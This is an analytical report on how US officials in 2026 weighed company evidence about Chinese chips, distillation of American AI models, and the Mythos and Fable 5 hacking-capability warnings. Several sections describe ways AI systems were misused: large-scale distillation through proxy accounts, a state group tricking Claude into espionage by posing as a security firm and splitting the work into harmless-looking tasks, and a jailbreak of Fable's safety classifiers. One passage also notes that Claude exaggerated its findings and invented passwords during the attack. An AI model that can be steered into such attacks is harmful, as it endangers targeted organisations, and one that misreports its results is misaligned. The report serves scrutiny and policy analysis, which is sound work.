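Chinese officials had to decide whether domestic chips were good enough for China to do without Nvidia. Huawei stood to gain if they thought so, since every H200 that Beijing keeps out is a possible sale for Huawei. Nvidia also benefited when American officials thought highly of Huawei's chips, because that was a reason to license H200 sales to China.

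Beijing's decisions suggest that it considered Chinese chips adequate for inference, the work of running a finished model, but still inadequate, or too scarce, for training. In July 2026 Chinese officials reportedly told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models. For inference, officials wanted them to use Chinese processors first. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, but most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

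Huawei's public claims deserve the same scrutiny as Nvidia's. Xu said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, but this was Huawei's own estimate, and Kiến Thức noted that it came without sales figures. Even if it was true, it didn't show that customers preferred Ascend, since both governments were limiting what Nvidia could sell. Xu also conceded that a single Huawei chip had less processing power than Nvidia's best. According to Reporter.gr, the two companies' specifications show that even the chips Huawei was still developing would fall short of the best that Nvidia already sold.

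Beijing can also learn about Huawei's chips from Chinese AI developers. Inc. Russia reported that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese companies still trained their models on Nvidia chips in 2026 and used domestic ones mainly for inference. These developers know from experience how Huawei's systems perform, and they lose time and money if officials overrate those systems. They may also exaggerate the systems' flaws, because complaints about domestic chips are their best argument for an import permit.

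## How much do official accusations of Chinese copying and hacking rest on company evidence?

In 2026 the US government accused Chinese companies of copying American AI models, first in general terms and then by name. American developers had already made most of these accusations, and the records that could support them are on the developers' servers. An outside analyst can compare Huawei's published specifications with Nvidia's, but has nothing similar to consult when Anthropic claims that a Chinese company copied its Claude models.

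### How a developer detects distillation

A single request made for distillation looks like ordinary use, because nothing in it shows whether the customer will read the answer or train a model on it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that any business might send, asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic becomes suspicious when variations of that prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

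To accuse a company, the developer then has to work out whether the accounts belong together, who controls them and what happened to the answers. The signs below come from Anthropic's report and from a government advisory summarised in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The last column lists gaps and other possible explanations.

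| Sign | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts share payment methods, timing or a fixed prompt | One operator runs them | Who the operator is; a reseller with many customers can look similar |
| Network addresses and account details match a company's staff | People at that company used the model | Whether they were distilling it or using it for everyday work |
| Requests continue day and night and repeat a narrow task | Software is collecting answers in bulk | Automated testing or a busy commercial product can look similar |
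| Requests ask the model to write out its reasoning | Someone wants examples of how to solve problems | Researchers and curious users ask for this too |
| Traffic follows a rival's product schedule | The answers feed a development project | How much the finished model owes to them |

Anthropic's strongest published case concerns MiniMax, a Chinese developer. Anthropic detected the suspected copying before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might switch as quickly, but Anthropic could also compare the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans.

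Proxy services that resell access to Claude make the evidence harder to interpret. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so people there often use these services, whatever they want Claude for. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. The number of exchanges that Anthropic attributes to a Chinese developer therefore depends on how it sorted this traffic, which no outsider can check without the logs. Anthropic has reasons to withhold them, since releasing them would compromise its customers' privacy and show distillers how to avoid detection. It says that other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. Their agreement adds some support because they have separate logs, but they also compete with the Chinese developers.

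Even complete logs would show only Claude's answers, not what the Chinese developer did with them, for which the only direct evidence would be the developer's own training records. An American company can therefore have strong evidence that a rival's staff used its model heavily but much weaker evidence that the rival's product is a copy.

### What the companies claimed in February 2026

In a letter of 12 February to the House committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. According to a Reuters report in The News, OpenAI said it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees getting around its access restrictions through third-party routers that hid their origin, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had been raising the issue privately since shortly after DeepSeek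 released its R1 model in January 2025.

Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. By its count, DeepSeek, the best known of the three and the one OpenAI had singled out, accounted for less than 1% of the total.

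In the same report, Anthropic used the findings to defend export controls, arguing that officials had misread China's rapid progress as a sign that the controls were failing, when much of that progress depended on American models. It added that distillation on this scale takes advanced chips. Training on another model's answers does take such chips, but collecting the answers takes little computing power, because Anthropic's chips generate them. The argument also makes the controls harder to test, since their supporters can attribute any strong Chinese model to distillation.

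DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters or CNN. It had addressed the question in September 2025, in its *Nature* paper on R1, which said that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The paper said the model might have learned from those answers indirectly, but denied that DeepSeek had included them on purpose. In his April testimony, Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack, and cited a DeepSeek paper on its use of external data. External data can come from many sources, so acknowledging its use does not amount to admitting a distillation attack.

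Others soon began citing the companies' claims as fact. An analysis in Just Security called it "now clear" that Chinese efficiency gains did not rest on engineering alone, citing the disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How much ability the answers could transfer

Anthropic's later figures were much larger. In a September report, it named seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Zhipu (Z.AI). The table uses the counts in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) alongside those from February. It converts answers into tokens, the word fragments that models process, using an assumed average of 2,000 per answer. It then compares the total with the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek reported using in the initial training of its V3 model.

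| Developer and period | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Share of V3's initial training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported in February | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.002% |
| Moonshot, reported in February | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 0.05% |
| MiniMax, reported in February | 13 million | 26 billion | 0.2% |
| Zhipu, June to July | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 0.05% |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 24 billion | 0.2% |
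| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 46 billion | 0.3% |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 302 billion | 2% |

These shares are too small to replace the initial training that gives a model its general knowledge. But developers use distilled answers mainly in post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks and needs far less data. DeepSeek showed this in its R1 paper by training smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. One of them beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests of mathematics and coding. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model on only 1,000 questions with reasoning from a Google model. This training and a technique that made their model reason for longer roughly doubled its score on a difficult mathematics competition.

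*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found a limit to this. Small models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style and impressed human raters, but improved little on tasks that were rare in the training examples. The paper concluded that developers would do better to build stronger underlying models. Together, these experiments suggest that distillation works best on a model that is already capable, and that the quality of the answers can matter more than their number. So DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have been useful, and Alibaba's 151 million do not prove that its models are copies.

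Some of the exchanges may not have produced training data. Infobae reported that Moonshot had secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and shown customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. Moonshot could have done this to provide a better service as well as to collect data. Alibaba also used Claude to build internal training infrastructure. In other cases, the number of answers may understate the benefit. DeepSeek had Claude grade responses, and even a short grade can teach a model a lot.

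Anthropic's counts are also difficult to reconcile. In a June letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, it said Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware. The September report counted 151 million exchanges between May and July, from just over 3,500 accounts. That traffic peaked at almost three million exchanges a day, so July could account for at most 93 million. That leaves at least 58 million in May and June, about twice the letter's total. Anthropic may have identified more traffic later, or the letter's count may have stopped early in June. The smaller number of accounts could also mean that the documents describe different operations.

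Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra made a much bolder estimate in July. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that he put America's lead at six to nine months and said it could have been a year to 18 months without distillation. On his figures, copying had halved America's lead. Checking this would require knowing how good Chinese models would have become without training on American models' answers, and no one can work that out from Anthropic's logs.

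Evidence from inside the Chinese companies emerged in November, when Reuters spoke to people familiar with their work. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, one person said better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Zhipu's next flagship model. Another said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot, which had started distilling models from Google and Meta instead. These people had no obvious reason to help Anthropic, so their accounts are good evidence that distillation was real and useful, though staff at a late project may prefer to blame foreign restrictions. Moonshot itself told a Chinese newspaper that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to its architecture.

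The same reporting suggests that computing power was the greater constraint. Moonshot expected its usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas data centres. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that action against distillation would affect intermediate releases sooner, while limits on remote computing would greatly affect the initial training of flagship models.

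### How the claims reached the government

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo accusing organisations based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" copying of American AI models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*). Two months earlier, Anthropic had also used the term "industrial-scale" and cited a similar number of accounts. A State Department cable then told diplomats to raise distillation with foreign governments. TechRadar reported that the cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three developers named in Anthropic's report.

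These similarities suggest that officials relied on Anthropic, but intelligence agencies could have found the same activity. Kratsios also promised to share information with American companies about distillation attempts. The government may have had information the companies lacked, or it may have planned to pass one company's findings to the others. The Chinese embassy in Washington opposed what it called the "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies and attributed China's progress to its own effort and international cooperation.

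Anthropic asked for help against Alibaba in its June letter. Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in Fortune that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. Admitting that a rival had extracted so much from Claude was partly against Anthropic's interest, because investors considering its planned share offering would want to know how easily others could copy its product. But the admission also gave investors an explanation for the rival's success other than better engineering, and it supported a request for government protection.

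By July Congress was considering further restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. One bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress review and block exports of advanced chips, much as it can arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January, before Anthropic published its first figures, so the figures could not have prompted the bill, but they gave its supporters another argument.

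### The accusation against Moonshot

Kratsios made a more specific accusation on 22 July, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. He wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had developed K3 by distilling Fable, Anthropic's most advanced public model. Moonshot had allegedly built an internal platform that could switch quickly between ways of reaching American models. According to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, Kratsios added that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, from the restricted Blackwell generation, and had used others in Thailand.

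*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) noted that Kratsios presented no evidence that Moonshot had trained K3 on Fable's answers. Fable had been public for only about five weeks when K3 appeared, and AI researchers disagreed about whether that was enough time. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reported that experts doubted Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities. Five weeks would have been very short for the initial training of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, but Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the final stages.

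The claims about chips probably did not come from Anthropic, because a developer's logs do not show what hardware a customer owns. Officials could have obtained this information from intelligence agencies, export investigators, chip sellers or data centres, but they did not name their source or say how many chips Moonshot had. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that Nvidia's head disagreed with the White House, but evidence of smuggling would have strengthened the case for tighter controls on Nvidia's products. The two hardware claims also differ legally, because acquiring the servers without a licence would break the export rules, whereas the rules did not cover renting computing power abroad until November.

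Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, and threatened sanctions. In the technical sense, a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's word choices. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that a model trained on watermarked text can pick up detectable traces of the pattern, even when only 5% of the training text carried it. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights within days, so independent researchers could have run such a test if an American developer had watermarked its answers and disclosed how. Bessent gave no such details. He may have meant only that Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, which they could have learned to do from web pages.

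### The September advisory

The government gave its most detailed account on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accused six developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and listed the models and abilities each had targeted.

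Parts of the advisory suggest sources beyond Anthropic. The agencies named StepFun, which is not on Anthropic's September list, and left out Xiaomi and SenseTime, which are. They also described targets at OpenAI, Google and xAI, and matched Chinese models with the American models that had supplied their training data. Intercepted messages could reveal such matches, but the American companies might also have inferred them from their logs. The agencies did not explain the basis for their claims about DeepSeek and Moonshot, and the only footnote in those passages cites DeepSeek's own technical report.

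Some of the agencies' details do not match public records. According to the agencies, DeepSeek extracted data from a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But most of those models came out after R1's release in January 2025, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in late September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside the period they gave. They also listed gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot had distilled, although OpenAI had released that model's weights under a licence that allows anyone to build on it.

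The agencies called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek had said in the same technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research. None of this disproves the main accusation, which several companies and the Chinese insiders support, but it suggests that the agencies combined material from several sources without checking every date.

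Anthropic published its September report two days after the advisory. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Anthropic had linked the Alibaba accounts through a single fixed prompt designed to extract Claude's reasoning. The shared prompt is good evidence of a single coordinated operation, but it does not identify the operator. The report and the advisory may draw on many of the same logs, because Anthropic had been giving technical indicators to the authorities since at least February.

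### An espionage campaign seen through one company's logs

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. The hackers told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six decision points per target.

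Anthropic also reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords, which made the attack less impressive. The company first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Nobody outside Anthropic could have found the error by examining the data.

Security researchers complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, which let other organisations search their own systems for the same intruder. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, argued that the attackers had used common open-source tools which existing defences would probably detect, and thought the missing indicators suggested that Anthropic did not want anyone to notice this. A more innocent explanation is that attackers who use common tools leave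 few distinctive traces, and that much of the evidence of Claude's role would be in Anthropic's logs. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Some people could therefore check parts of the account, but the public could not identify those people or learn what they had found.

Politicians responded within days. Senator Chris Murphy called for AI regulation as a national priority, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that companies seeking regulatory capture were manipulating Murphy. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Dario Amodei to testify in December, and Logan Graham, who led Anthropic's team that tested AI for dangerous abilities, appeared before its members. In its invitation, the committee treated the incident as a demonstration of what state hackers could do with commercial AI. It relied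 on Anthropic's account for that conclusion, including the attribution to China, which the Chinese embassy in Washington denied.

### Earlier accusations by security firms

Companies were naming state hackers long before they had AI models to protect. In February 2013 the American security firm Mandiant published *APT1*, which accused Unit 61398 of the Chinese army of stealing data from 141 organisations since 2006. China's defence ministry denied the accusation and pointed out that hackers often use other people's network addresses. But Mandiant had released more than 3,000 indicators of the group's activity, so other firms and victims could check their own records for it. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five officers of the unit, after an investigation that could draw on victims' testimony and the government's own evidence.

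Mandiant profited from the attention. Less than a year after the report, the security company FireEye bought Mandiant for about $1 billion. But the later charges suggest the report's central claim was sound. In the GTG-1002 case, other organisations had much less to search for.

Even accurate reports can give officials a distorted picture if companies choose which threats to publish. *A Tale of Two Cybers* (2020), by Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, examined about 700 public threat reports from 2009 to 2019. Of the 629 from commercial firms, only 82 (13%) discussed threats to civil society, such as attacks on activists, journalists and human rights groups, and fewer still focused on them, although independent researchers had documented many such attacks. Maschmeyer and colleagues attributed the gap to the market, since security firms investigate threats to customers who can pay and advertise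 their skill by exposing famous attackers. Deibert directs the Citizen Lab, which specialises in threats to civil society, so he had a professional interest in the result, but the reports were public and others could repeat the count.

AI developers have a similar selection problem. They can observe misuse of their own models, but they receive no logs when someone runs an open-weight model on private hardware. They also have little commercial reason to publish evidence that American companies distil one another's models. Officials who count the published cases may conclude that foreign states are responsible for most of the misuse, even though the count partly reflects which cases American companies are most able and willing to report.

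## What did US officials do when companies warned them about new AI models?

In 2026 companies gave American officials two urgent warnings that new American models might help hackers. In April Anthropic warned them about its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. Officials met the company and, in June, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models. Ten days later, the government acted on a warning from Amazon about another Anthropic model, Fable 5, by imposing export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw it worldwide. Officials reacted far more forcefully to Amazon's warning, although Anthropic's had much better public evidence.

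### Anthropic's warning about Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said the model could outdo human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it to organisations that could use it to repair their own software before attackers had similar tools, and did not sell it openly. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that this programme, Project Glasswing, started with 12 American technology and financial companies, including Amazon and Microsoft. It then added about 40 software companies in consultation with US security agencies.

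Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that some people in the industry suspected the warning was a marketing ploy. Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI sells competing models, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Both Altman and Anthropic stood to gain if people believed their claims.

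On 17 April Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) quoted a Trump adviser who said Wiles would hear Amodei out, sort truth from nonsense and "start to plot a way forward". Bessent led the administration's response to the Mythos model, largely because hackers might use such a model to attack the financial system. The White House afterwards called the meeting productive and constructive, but neither side's statement described what Mythos could do. When reporters asked Trump that day whether Anthropic had met officials at the White House, he said he had no idea, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsmax.

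The Treasury and other agencies already wanted access to Mythos, so some of the officials judging the warning were also potential users. One US official complained to Axios that Anthropic was successfully using the model "to find friendly ears in the government."

David Sacks, the White House adviser, had previously accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. On his podcast he said people always had to ask whether an Anthropic warning was a tactic, but he judged the one about Mythos "more on the real side". His view carried some weight because he was a critic, but he based it on a general trend in which models that write better code also find more bugs and can combine several into an attack. That trend makes the warning plausible, but it would apply to any strong coding model and doesn't show how dangerous Mythos was.

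Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, said Mythos was not a "special model" and predicted that other companies would have similar systems within months, with Chinese open-weight models following a year to 18 months later. A company interested only in promoting its product would probably not have said its lead was so short, although the short lead also made the warning sound more urgent.

### What Britain's tests showed

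By the day of the White House meeting, UK AISI had published its own tests of Mythos Preview, so officials did not have to rely on Anthropic's word. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was less exceptional on easier tasks. According to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*, its score of more than 85% on apprentice-level tasks was close to the scores of rivals such as GPT-5.4.

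Real attacks require many such steps in a row. UK AISI therefore built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and estimated that people would need 20 hours to do it. Mythos captured the whole network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Mythos's results varied widely between attempts, which the average doesn't show. Three attempts completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Ten attempts are also too few to measure reliability. At the usual 95% confidence level, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%.

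The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones because no one was defending it and there was no penalty for setting off security alerts. UK AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems.

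In May, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which captured the company network in six of ten attempts and completed the industrial simulation in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also moved well ahead of the trend that UK AISI had estimated in February, The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The newer Mythos still outperformed GPT-5.5, but Clark's prediction that competitors would soon have similar systems already looked sound.

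These results support the substance of Anthropic's warning. They are less useful for judging whether the company was right to keep Mythos from the public, because that depends on how many attackers would have used the model and how well real defences would have worked.

### The June executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It puts the director of the NSA in charge of deciding, based on classified tests, how much hacking ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme under which developers can ask whether a model qualifies, let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. This part of the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing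 of new models.

Other provisions gave agencies 30 days to prioritise protecting military and civilian government computers. The Treasury, with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, also had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute fixes.

Companies appear to have influenced the review period. BGR, a lobbying firm, notes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days and that some in the industry had pushed for 14. The rest of the order barely changed. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May.

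It is harder to tell how much the Mythos warning influenced the order. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had spent ten weeks working closely with the government as officials developed the order's approach, so that work began within days of the April meeting. The scheme also resembles Project Glasswing, since both give selected defenders early access to a model. But CAISI was already testing unreleased models before Mythos, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that it was extending that work to more companies. Officials might have written a similar order somewhat later without any warning from Anthropic.

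The scheme was meant to give officials their own measurements of a new model before its release. It did not yet exist on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5.

### Three days on the market

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests connected with hacking. The timeline below draws on Anthropic's statements and on Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), with times in US Eastern time.

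| Date in June and July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, tells senior officials that Amazon's researchers have found a jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a Commerce Department letter that requires a licence before any foreign national can use either model |
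| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users worldwide lose access |
| 26 June | The department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The licence requirement applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. (The gap also matters for the later accusation that Moonshot built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Fable. Of the five weeks or so between Fable's release and K3's, Fable was offline for more than half.)

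A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times before it released Fable 5 and that nobody had objected. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards before launch.

But relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad, partly because of a dispute with the Pentagon and partly because of worries about who had Mythos. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations due to receive the model, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. After learning that a foreign organisation with such ties had access, officials threatened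 Anthropic with export controls for the first time, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said it had cut off a global telecoms firm without any such threat.

The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. A powerful agency therefore already favoured the measure that followed when Amazon gave its warning. The warning may have affected the timing of the government's action more than its choice of measure.

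*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports another motive, unrelated to Amazon. One person said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which group this was or how officials had learned of it. Anthropic said officials never raised the matter when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls with the company.

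### How serious was the fault?

The administration argued that users could bypass the barrier between Fable and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reported that Sacks wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model and that he had refused. Officials told Politico that they had turned to export controls only after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided everything by pausing access.

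Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow fault, and that the letter of 12 June contained no specifics. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the bypass exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue.

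The accounts of the refusal can be reconciled. Amodei argued during the calls that the fault was too narrow to matter much. Officials who wanted Fable off the market could reasonably treat this as a refusal, while Anthropic could maintain that it had never refused to repair anything. Anthropic eventually repaired the fault by retraining a classifier, which it announced after more than two weeks of work. If it really had only 90 minutes, it could meet the demand in time only by withdrawing the model.

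Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, reported for Politico that the White House checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and believed it had "proof". Wired's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reported that the NSA believed it was possible to remove Fable's guardrails. If the agency meant all of them, it contradicted Anthropic, which said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities. If it meant only that some safeguards could fail, Anthropic agreed and had said so at launch. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* pointed out that the government published neither its order nor its reasons, so outsiders could not tell which the NSA meant.

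The word "jailbreak" made the disagreement worse because it covers faults of very different severity. Anthropic had set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. A user who gets past the classifiers may then obtain nothing dangerous. Anthropic said Amazon's finding was in this category, but also called the finding a borderline case.

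Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and supported Anthropic. She wrote that what it described was "not a jailbreak" because the researchers had obtained only help that defenders need (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). She has relevant expertise, but Anthropic chose to show her the report, and companies normally choose readers they expect to agree with them. Officials may also have discounted outside experts because of their perceived politics. Axios reported that the administration viewed a security expert whom Anthropic had enlisted as a "radical Democrat".

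Anthropic gave more evidence when the controls ended. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws as Fable. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, a detail missing from Anthropic's statement of 12 June. Every model Anthropic tested, at least eight, could produce the same demonstration.

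Someone with Amazon's report could repeat these tests, which makes them much stronger evidence than a company's opinion of its own safeguards. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also reported that, by all accounts, the abilities in the report were not cutting-edge. The tests don't rule out that the bypass could have exposed something worse.

According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also rejects more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had justified the controls. But this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in reporting the findings favourably. In a statement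 quoted in Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said only that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

### What a comparison test would have told officials

Before imposing the controls, officials could have given other public models the same tasks that Amazon had given Fable, which would probably have taken only hours. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic already claimed to have confirmed that GPT-5.5 and other models had the same level of ability. Officials had good reason not to rely on that claim, but the NSA or CAISI could have repeated the comparison.

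The result would have mattered because the case for withdrawing Fable depended on what the bypass let an attacker do that other tools did not. Suppose officials thought there was a 50% chance that the bypass was serious, meaning that it unlocked abilities only Mythos had. Weaker models would still have perhaps a 30% chance of matching Fable's results if it was serious, because Amazon might have demonstrated it on easy examples. If the bypass was minor, the chance might be 95%. A match would then have lowered the officials' estimate that the bypass was serious from 50% to 24%, while a failure by the weaker models would have raised it to 93%.

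A 24% chance of serious danger could still justify a short pause. To reduce the uncertainty further, testers would have needed to try the bypass on harder tasks that Mythos 5 could complete but weaker models could not. The table shows how the two tests would have worked together.

| Do weaker models match Amazon's results? | Does the bypass work on tasks only Mythos 5 can do? | What officials could have concluded |
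|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The fault gives attackers little they cannot get elsewhere, so an ordinary repair is enough |
| Yes | Yes | Amazon's examples understate the danger, and the model may need to come off the market until Anthropic repairs it |
| No | No | Fable gives some help that other models do not, so the repair is urgent but the danger is limited |
| No | Yes | Attackers gain a broad new ability, which is the strongest case for withdrawal |

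Anthropic's later results show that the answer to the first question is yes. On the second question, Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities specific to Mythos. The NSA's reported view suggests the opposite, but neither Anthropic nor the NSA has published a test that would settle the question.

A comparison would also have raised doubts about using an export control. If Anthropic's results are right, a Chinese company already had a model that could do everything in Amazon's demonstration. Barring foreigners from Fable could not keep that ability from China, though the ban did keep it from British and Canadian researchers at Anthropic.

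Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers. But an administration official told Axios that no other model was a national security threat, because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. By that reasoning, the danger is the underlying model's ability, regardless of which part of it the bypass released.

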